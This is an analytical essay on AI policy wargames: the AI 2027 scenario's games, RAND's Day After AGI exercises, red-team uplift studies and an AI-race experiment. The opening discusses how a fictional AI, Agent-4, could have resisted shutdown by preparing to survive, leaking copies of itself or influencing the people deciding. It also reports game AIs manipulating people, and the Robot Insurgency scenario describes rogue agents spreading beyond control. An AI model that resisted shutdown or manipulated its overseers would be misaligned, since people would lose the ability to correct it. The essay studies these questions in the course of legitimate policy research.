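After the team published *AI 2027*, a reader raised a good objection to the slowdown ending. There, the company's oversight committee begins to suspect its most advanced AI, Agent-4, and cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. The reader asked why Agent-4, which is brilliant and runs the company's cybersecurity, would let this happen. It could have prepared to survive a shutdown, arranged for a competitor to get a copy of it, or tried to influence the people who would make the decision.

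One of the scenario's authors replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, that the committee might decide out of its sight, and that acting early would have been very risky for it. The author added that if Agent-4 could have talked its way out, the slowdown ending was less likely, since the race ending already showed something similar. When the reader pressed further, the author said that none of these strategies had come up in the team's wargames, though perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The author also called the objection the best the team had received.

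The reply is candid and rests only partly on the games. But the absence of a move is among the weakest kinds of evidence a game can provide. A player may not have thought of the move, may have rejected it as too dangerous, or may have had too little time left in the turn. Only the second explanation supports the scenario. Asking AI players in the debrief which plans they had considered and dropped would help distinguish between these explanations.

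The number of games is also small. If each game has a chance *m* of containing a certain move, the chance of never seeing it in 25 independent games is

(1 − *m*)²⁵.

This falls below 5% only when *m* is above about 11%. So a move that players make one time in ten could have gone unseen even if every game had presented the opportunity. Many games wouldn't have, because the dice gave the AI good intentions or because nobody tried to shut it down. If only eight games were relevant, *m* could be as high as 31%. These figures also cover only what a human player does in half an hour, and a superintelligence would be good at the kind of planning that such a player can't manage in that time.

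In Kwa's second game, the AIs did try to influence the people around them, and it helped them win. The situation wasn't quite the one the reader had described, but it was close enough to suggest that the AIs hadn't done this in the earlier games because of the particular players and set-ups.

### Scenario and game as evidence for each other

If a game starts from a scenario and its results are then added to that scenario, the two can agree even when both are wrong. How much this matters depends on the part of the scenario.

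A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In Adler's game, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players thought of the forecast. Superintelligence would have arrived on schedule in the game even if the forecast was badly wrong, so its arrival is not evidence for the forecast's timing. The same goes for the theft of the weights, which happens before play begins, and for the odds of a misaligned AI.

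The players' own choices can be evidence of how real people would act. Suppose a former official playing the president takes control of the AI company, and that this is twice as likely to happen in a game if real presidents are inclined to do it than if they aren't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that real presidents are so inclined should raise that to 67%. A second game adds less evidence if the same facilitator runs it and rules on what the takeover achieves, and less still if the players already know the story. The Montréal announcement lists *AI 2027* as recommended background reading, so players who read it arrive knowing what a president, a company and an AI did in the published version.

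The team can therefore learn something about politics from the games, but very little about technology. Yet the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post that suggests further research, says the team knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI, and asks for help in working out how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal. The post also says that nobody has publicly gamed out the rival plans, such as an indefinite halt or a single international project, in nearly as much depth. Plan A may look better than they do partly because the team has had more chances to fix its flaws.

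Outsiders could avoid this circularity by starting games from scenarios that disagree with *AI 2027*, such as one in which automated research speeds up progress only slightly, and by using facilitators who find those scenarios plausible. If governments still reacted too late, the finding would no longer depend on the original forecast. The organisers have made this somewhat easier by inviting players to devise their own variants. They also offer $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changes the organisers' minds about an important forecast.

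## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: advising the US president in an AI crisis

RAND, which ran Cold War games in the 1950s, now runs short exercises in which participants advise the US president during an AI crisis. They are all on the same side, and nobody plays China, a technology company or the AI. The difficulty is agreeing on what has happened and what to recommend.

RAND calls the series Infinite Potential and each exercise in it a "Day After AGI" game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though some experts reserve the term for systems that quickly go far beyond human ability.

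### How a session runs

A session takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in the most detail.

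In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on an unfolding crisis and answers questions. The participants discuss what the United States should try to achieve, review options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or develops unexpectedly, and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or reduce the damage.

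The exercises involve only light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests and responsibilities, but can depart from them and needn't imitate any real secretary. According to the reports, the exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics, foreign relations and the weak points in the country's networks much as they are on the day of play. Officials can therefore draw on what they know about their own departments, which would be harder in the fast-changing world of the AI Futures Project's exercise.

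The designers kept the sessions short so that they could repeat them with many kinds of people. One drawback is that the group's first recommendation doesn't change what happens in the second turn, because the designers write both turns in advance and nobody adjudicates. Participants can revise a plan but don't see its consequences. RAND describes this as a tabletop exercise, although it is close to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game.

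### Why RAND asks for plans instead of forecasts

Smith and colleagues start from the view that AGI could have enormous effects but that nobody knows what form they will take. They infer that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through laws and policies made in advance, and more likely to develop policy in response to crises and incidents. The government can still prepare by writing contingency plans for events it can't predict.

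Note-takers therefore listen for answers to three questions:

- Which key issues did participants need to make a judgement about, and what information did they look for?
- Which capabilities did they wish the government had?
- Which playbooks, meaning response plans, did they want somebody to have written and checked already?

Each answer suggests work that could start now. If advisers spend much of a meeting arguing about who attacked them, for example, the government could invest in tracing attacks more quickly. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND described the goal of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page argues more generally that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

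This is a sensible use of the method, and Smith and colleagues cite Parson to support it. But the claim that policy will come mostly from crises is a judgement about American politics. The exercises don't test it, because every session begins with a crisis.

### Robot Insurgency: an attack without a known author

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026, slightly sooner than usual. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible.

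A week later, they can attribute the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have since spread through computer systems all over the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In the first turn, participants recommended very different things depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in it |
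|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before it spreads | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the advisers had to choose. Participants also said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. That is worrying, because the government would then face the most pressure to act forcefully when it knew least about whom to act against.

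Participants described some measures as "no-regret" options, meaning that they made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

A simplified example with invented scores shows why attribution matters so much. In this example, the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and the United States takes the no-regret measures whichever is responsible.

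| Additional response | Score if China did it | Score if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 80 | 0 |
| Cooperate with China | 10 | 80 |
| Nothing more until investigators have an answer | 50 | 50 |

If the two suspects are equally likely, mobilising scores 40 on average, cooperating 45 and waiting 50. Waiting is the best choice whenever the chance that China did it is between about 43% and 62%. An adviser who knew which suspect was responsible would always score 80, 30 points more than by waiting. But waiting is only attractive if little goes wrong in the meantime. If a rogue AI is responsible and spreads so fast that waiting scores 30 rather than 50, the average for waiting falls to 40, and cooperating with China becomes the better choice.

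### What the advisers wanted

Smith and colleagues derive seven capabilities and five playbooks from the discussions, and for many of these note how many of the four groups raised the point.

| What participants wanted | Groups |
|---|---|
| Faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks | 4 |
| A way to shut down particular machines and infrastructure without shutting down everything | 4 |
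| A means of counterattacking the AI | 4 |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 |
| International cooperation, including with China | 4 |
| A plan for communicating with the public | 2 |
| Communications that the AI has not compromised | 1 |

Participants didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They noticed that shutting down robots would require help from the companies that make them, many of which are abroad, and that an off switch might have to be physical in case the AI controlled the software. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two groups that discussed the public, some people wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others replied that civilians might destroy machines the country needed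 to recover.

The number of groups that raised a point is a poor guide to its importance. Only one group observed that an AI in control of the world's networks would probably control the telephone system too, yet almost everything else in the table requires officials to talk to companies, allies or the public. A point like this needs to come up in only one session, because communications engineers can then check how much of the communications system would still work.

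Other findings were shaped more by the scenario. The designers hid the attacker's identity, and their outline of the first turn has the government struggling to identify the attacker and considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that participants discussed both. Participants contributed more by working out that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible and identifying measures that would be useful against any attacker.

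Participants also had no budget, so they could ask for backup systems, a back channel to Beijing and a new analysis unit without giving anything up. As a result, the exercises can't show which of these the government should pay for first. Giving each group a fixed sum to divide among the options would be an easy improvement.

Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario described. Smith and colleagues conclude that the government should build capabilities and resilience beforehand. But none of the twelve items is meant to keep a developer from losing control of its AI, probably because participants had just heard about 26 deaths and been asked how to respond. This omission is a reason not to read the list as a complete policy, and Smith and colleagues warn that it isn't exhaustive.

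### Who the advisers were

RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then found others through recommendations and approached policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The officials who came included former deputy secretaries, political appointees, civil servants and a few military officers. The analysts came from RAND, universities and other think tanks.

| Current or former role | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
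|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

About a third of the 50 places went to people with government experience, and the fourth run was the only one in which everyone had it. In the third, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a point but not which groups, so readers can't compare the officials' run with the junior analysts' run. Comparing one run of each kind would have been weak evidence, but it could have given a first idea of whether these exercises need former cabinet members, who are presumably much harder to schedule.

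The team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is good practice for a workshop, but it makes the runs harder to compare, because a later group may have raised a point only because of the new wording. Smith and colleagues call their results an "initial view" and are waiting for more runs before looking for trends.

### Two Moonshots: opposite advice from the same briefing

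*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a slower crisis. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

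The advisers had to decide whether to believe either claim. A $200 billion budget doesn't make a 12-month deadline realistic, and a company that wants help from the government has a reason to exaggerate. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims itself, and to have a framework for working with AI companies in place before one asked for help. They also discussed what was holding American companies back. Many favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

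Participants disagreed most about what the United States should do about China. Their disagreement followed from their beliefs about how large a lead the first country to build AGI would gain and how safe AGI would be. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage were more willing to speed up American AI or act against the Chinese programme, even if this made relations between the two powers less stable. They also thought there was little time and wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who saw AGI as a threat to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

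The two beliefs can be put into one rough calculation. Suppose a crash programme raises the chance that the United States is first by *a*, and raises the chance of a catastrophe by *r*. Let *B* be the cost of coming second and *C* the cost of a catastrophe. The programme is worthwhile if

*a* × *B* > *r* × *C*.

If *a* is 20 percentage points and *r* is 5, an adviser should support the programme only if coming second would be more than a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. With *C* at 100, an adviser who puts *B* at 50 should support it and one who puts *B* at 10 should oppose it, even though they agree on both probabilities.

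Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. That would help, since *B* is small if China could catch up within months. But part of the dispute is about how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with a disaster for everyone, which intelligence agencies can't determine. Participants also meant different things by AGI, and their definitions affected how long they thought the government had to act. An agreed definition might have prevented some of the disagreement.

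Predd and colleagues say these beliefs motivated the advice. But people who already favour competing with China could also find reasons to think that the first mover wins. Asking participants for their beliefs before the briefing would help a little to show which came first. A better test would be to give half the groups an intelligence assessment that any lead will last, give the other half one that it won't, and compare their recommendations.

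Two Moonshots also can't show whether China would have agreed to a deal, because nobody played China. Advisers could recommend a deal, and no player had a reason to refuse it. In Kwa's two games with the AI Futures Project, the other side's bargaining position largely decided whether a pause succeeded.

### What hundreds of runs add

According to Girven, by October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, with about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

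More runs make it clearer how common a reaction is and give rare ideas more chances to come up. The table assumes that the groups are independent and that RAND draws them from the same kind of people. For a point that every group raised, the middle column gives the smallest share of all groups of this kind that could raise it and still produce a unanimous result at least one time in twenty.

| Runs of a scenario | Smallest share consistent with unanimity | Chance of hearing an idea that 1 group in 20 would have |
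|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 19% |
| 6 | 61% | 26% |
| 10 | 74% | 40% |
| 26 | 89% | 74% |

All four Robot Insurgency groups, for example, wanted a way to counterattack the AI, but half of similar groups might not have. The last column matters more for RAND's purposes. A team collecting overlooked problems should run the exercise well over four times and look for participants who differ from the earlier ones.

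RAND's 2026 reports cover more exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with an AI-generated virus. The most recent report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), combines 26 games, held from April 2025 to May 2026, in which advanced AI severely disrupts the economy. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets.

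After 26 games, we can be fairly confident that similar people given these scenarios would say the same things, but not that they would be right. The designers chose a severe economic disruption as the starting point, so players' warnings about lost jobs are little evidence of how likely such losses are. More games would not change this, because every group would begin from the same premise. Players' views on what existing programmes could and couldn't do would be more useful, and labour economists could then check them. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) takes a step in this direction by using five exercises alongside interviews and a literature review.

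Repeating the exercise also doesn't show what the game contributed. RAND has not published a comparison with similar people who read the same briefing and then held an ordinary meeting or wrote down their advice. Those people might have produced much the same list. Girven hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as AI speeds up, but that would require a standard for a good decision, and the format has neither a correct answer nor an adjudicated outcome.

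Smith and colleagues proposed a useful comparison in which future groups would play Robot Insurgency either with the ability to attribute the attack quickly or in a country that had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If those groups reached agreement sooner, or did not recommend moves against China that they later regretted, RAND would have some evidence about which capability to build first. RAND would need to assign groups to the two versions at random, because a group of former officials might do better in either one.

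Researchers can also learn more from repeating an exercise if they change the country and the crisis. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe using the Day After format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks.

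The European groups had several of the same needs as the American ones. They wanted their own technical experts, so that they didn't have to rely on a developer's account of its model. They lacked an overview of which infrastructure was exposed, and they wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly. This overlap makes it less likely that the needs are specific to one scenario or to Washington, although RAND helped to run both sets of exercises and looked for similar things in each.

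The Europeans also spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine matter for the cybersecurity agency, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds for a national crisis in advance. The American groups in Robot Insurgency didn't have this problem, because the deaths in Los Angeles had already made it clear that they faced a crisis.

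## Exercises on misuse: biological attack and AI-run cyberattack

The attackers in Robot Insurgency turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. In other exercises, people use AI to do harm. Some of these ask players to plan an attack, give an AI to only some of them, and compare the results. Others ask players to respond to an attack and record what they find difficult. (Players also take the attacker's part in disinformation games, but mainly in order to learn how manipulation works.)

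### Attackers with and without a language model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the best-known exercise with a comparison group. RAND set up "red teams", groups that play an adversary, to find out whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack. The exercise is now out of date because it used the language models of 2023.

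Twelve teams of three people played malicious non-state groups. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. One team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks to write attack plans, which they did not carry out, and each member could spend at most 80 hours. Experts scored each plan's biological and logistical feasibility on a nine-point scale.

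This exercise is unusual among role-plays about AI because it included four teams that had internet access but no language model. Without them, a worrying plan from a team with a language model would be weak evidence that the model had helped, since the same people might have found everything with a search engine.

The models made no clear difference to the plans' scores. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without one. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 lower. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce an overall gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk".

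The word "measurably" matters because the study had only twelve teams. Treated as a simple comparison of eight teams with four, the published figures are compatible with an effect between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.8. RAND would have needed roughly four times as many teams to halve that range. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

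Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their results were sensitive to who was in each team. An additional team, chosen for its skill at getting round the models' safeguards, scored highest in the study. One team isn't enough to show whether that skill was the reason, but its score suggests that an average over ordinary users could miss the people who matter most. The researchers wanted future studies to include more models and participants, with fewer irrelevant differences between teams.

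The role-play made teams choose an approach, notice what they didn't know and fit the parts together, which a written test of biological knowledge would have missed. These are the tasks where a model might help or mislead most. But the teams were researchers playing attackers. Real attackers may be less educated or more determined, and they have to avoid the police while they work. An expert's score for a plan is also only a rough guide to whether anybody could carry it out.

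### Later trials with stronger models

More recent studies still use a comparison group but no role-play. Novices with little training in biology attempt assigned tasks instead of inventing an attack, which makes success easier to measure.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the tasks right, and those who also had language models got over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On many of the tests, the novices with models came close to human experts or beat them. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which they scored 0.534 and the internet-only group 0.582, a difference too small to mean much.

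Results from a physical laboratory were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group each participant was in, so they couldn't choose a method that favoured one result. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the whole sequence of core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

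So few people finished the sequence that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Still, the contrast with the computer tasks is large enough to take seriously. A model can supply an answer, but a novice also needs manual skill and enough experience to notice when something has gone wrong. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is no reassurance about the much more capable models available at the end of 2026. It does mean that a high score on a written test is a poor substitute for watching people attempt the laboratory work.

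### What defenders discuss when the virus is already spreading

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. Several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

Shenk and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats, making existing attackers somewhat more effective, or as a "game changer". Their advice also depended on whether they thought the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Participants disagreed about when an incident would justify escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

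The discussions could not settle whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer, because the scenario took it as given that a virus had been made with AI. Trials with comparison groups from 2025 and early 2026 offer direct evidence: language models gave novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks and at most a modest one in laboratory work. This gives advisers some reason to watch for people who have laboratory skills but lack knowledge, because a model could supply that knowledge.

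The discussions covered what a health ministry should buy, which a trial doesn't indicate even if it finds that a model triples novices' accuracy. Early warning is a sensible first choice partly because it also helps against natural outbreaks, so the case for it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a similar exercise for senior international figures at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. NTI (2025) says its scenario "exposed the devastating consequences" of misusing AI in biology. NTI wrote those consequences itself, so "exposed" overstates what the scenario showed.

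### Cyber Surprise

RAND used its "Day After" format for exercises on computer attacks long before anyone applied it to AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise run six times between January and June 1995. In its scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia while the United States faced attacks on its information systems. Earlier exercises in the same format dealt with nuclear proliferation.

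Cyber Surprise, which Girven includes in the current AGI series, has also had six runs. In it, China suddenly deploys an AI for cyber operations that is better than what the United States has. As in Two Moonshots, nobody plays China.

The groups faced a dilemma over whether to warn the owners of vulnerable systems. A warning would give the owners a chance to protect themselves, but it might also reveal to China what American intelligence had discovered and cause alarm before anyone had a remedy.

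Telling only some of the owners is a compromise, but a leak becomes more likely as more of them are told. If each organisation that receives a secret warning has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. A government could therefore keep a warning to the largest power companies fairly quiet, but it should assume that China will learn of a warning to every water utility. If it warns that many organisations, it may as well publish the details that help people defend themselves.

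Shamir and colleagues report that the European officials in the exercises on criminal cyberattacks reached a compatible view. The officials thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. Their problem was easier in one respect, because criminals were abusing a model whose developer the government knew and had funded.

Their second turn removed that advantage. A competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it privately. The government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring a single company. This is a good use of a second turn because it tests whether the first plan depended on a convenient feature of the scenario.

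The role of allies remained unresolved in Cyber Surprise. Allies could help trace and resist an attack, but each additional government that receives intelligence could leak it. The Europeans similarly argued over whether to share intelligence only within small, trusted groups or more widely, possibly even with potential adversaries. Nobody plays the allies in Cyber Surprise. Adding a second table of players to represent, for example, Japan or Britain would make the exercise harder to schedule but would let the advisers consult an ally.

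A more recent exercise did include an opponent. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of Congress from both parties play the American government and an AI agent play Beijing in a crisis set in 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The lawmakers weighed responses to simulated attacks on American infrastructure in a conflict over Taiwan, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

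### The Army asks its suppliers

On 27 April 2026 the US Army held a half-day exercise at the Pentagon called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. Fourteen senior executives from technology companies took part, along with officials from the Army and the military's Cyber Command. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names twelve of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, and reports that two others asked to remain anonymous. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, designed the exercise.

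The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had turned into a cyberwar against American military networks. The enemy used AI to launch waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could follow. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the format as a free-form seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and then officers and officials asked questions. Nobody simulated the attacks in detail or determined whether a suggestion would have succeeded.

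Afterwards the Army said it would quickly buy some of the tools discussed and test them in two cyber defence units, using money set aside before the exercise. It also began to consider a "risk continuum", a policy under which the required level of human involvement would depend on the situation. AI now helps to detect intrusions. Under this policy, AI agents might also act against intruders without waiting for human approval, especially in wartime. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict.

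Whether war really favours more autonomy depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an apparent attack is real, *L* the damage an agent prevents by acting immediately instead of waiting for a person, and *F* the harm it does by acting on a false alarm, such as disconnecting a supply system that was working normally. The agent should act alone if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

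which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*L* + *F*). The table uses invented values.

| Situation | *L* | *F* | Act alone if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| War, where only delay costs more | 300 | 20 | 6% |
| War, where mistakes also cost much more | 300 | 150 | 33% |

In the second row, war is a reason to give agents more freedom. In the third, agents should be surer than in peacetime before they act alone, because troops depend on the systems that an agent might wrongly shut down. An enemy who knew that the agents acted alone could also provoke false alarms. A risk continuum could account for all this, but only if it covers the harm from errors as well as the speed of attacks.

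### When the sponsor wants a particular answer

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the exercise as part of an effort "designed to accelerate adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense". The Army invited companies, many of which sell agents or the models behind them, and gave them a scenario in which humans were too slow. Afterwards, it considered giving agents more autonomy. An exercise with this purpose, guest list and scenario seems unlikely to have produced the opposite advice.

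That doesn't make the advice wrong. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 points, none of them a product. He was more interested in staff, organisation and how much risk to accept. An army can also reasonably ask suppliers what they can offer. But the result is closer to a consultation with industry than to a test of whether autonomous agents defend networks well.

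Some independent evidence supports the Army's premise about the threat. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion stated in its title. This makes it more plausible that defenders will face a much larger number of capable attackers, but it does not settle how much freedom the defenders' own agents should have.

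In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years. Experts describe an inevitable catastrophe, the press treats their description as evidence of the threat, and the resulting fear is supposed to make Washington act. Lawson was responding to an October 2026 report that AI companies were hurrying to educate members of Congress and rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI disaster, probably a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months.

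Lawson's criticism is strongest against exercises whose scenario assumes the conclusion, and it would be a mistake to cite Cyber Surprise or the Army's seminar as evidence that such attacks are coming. The criticism is much weaker against studies with a comparison group. RAND's red teams could have shown that language models made attackers more dangerous, but in 2024 RAND reported that the models had made no measurable difference.

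Independent funding reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which runs the Day After AGI games, is funded by operating income and philanthropic gifts, and RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. But a centre set up to study AGI will naturally write scenarios in which AGI matters a lot.

The Army could get better evidence by combining the two designs. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests of attacking agents now need live defenders because the agents have become too capable for simpler settings, although such tests are expensive and depend on the defenders' skill. The same set-up could test the proposed policy. Human defenders would protect copies of a military network with the help of agents that act alone in some sessions and wait for approval in others. Some sessions would contain no attack. Referees would count the attacks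 stopped and the working systems disconnected by mistake.

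## A laboratory version of the AI race: 338 people choosing between safe and unsafe development

A role-play involves so many factors that it is hard to tell which of them made the players race. A laboratory experiment removes nearly all of them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers choose repeatedly between two options, Safe and Unsafe, for small amounts of real money. The players couldn't talk, negotiate, spy or pass laws. This made the experiment much less realistic, but it let the researchers calculate what a choice was worth and watch more than 170 pairs play by the same rules.

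### Mathematical models of a race

The experiment grew out of formal models of AI races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.) Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

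If none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the stable choice for each is

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Suppose *μ* is 1 and *e* is 1, so that a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Two teams then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%. With half as much enmity, two teams choose complete safety. Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate.

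Each team in that model chooses only once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divided the race into rounds, so that a company can react to what its rival did. Unsafe companies move *v* times as fast as Safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. In a short race, where the final prize dwarfs any earnings along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Two companies are both better off Safe than both Unsafe if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. Above this level, the risk outweighs the benefit of getting the prize sooner.
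- A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe should choose Safe only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If Unsafe companies are 50% faster, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, the companies would all prefer a Safe race but tend to end up in an Unsafe one. Han and colleagues argue against restraining Unsafe development when the risk is below 33%, because it leaves the companies better off. But they count only the companies' own payoffs, so the argument fails if the public bears much of the risk.

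### The rules of the experiment

Han and Fernández Domingos, a researcher in Brussels, turned this model into an online game. Each player took the part of a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose at the same moment. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a small amount each round, in experimental currency:

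| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had taken the most steps won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, and the winner's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced their own risk. A player who finished behind faced none, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

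### What the choices are worth

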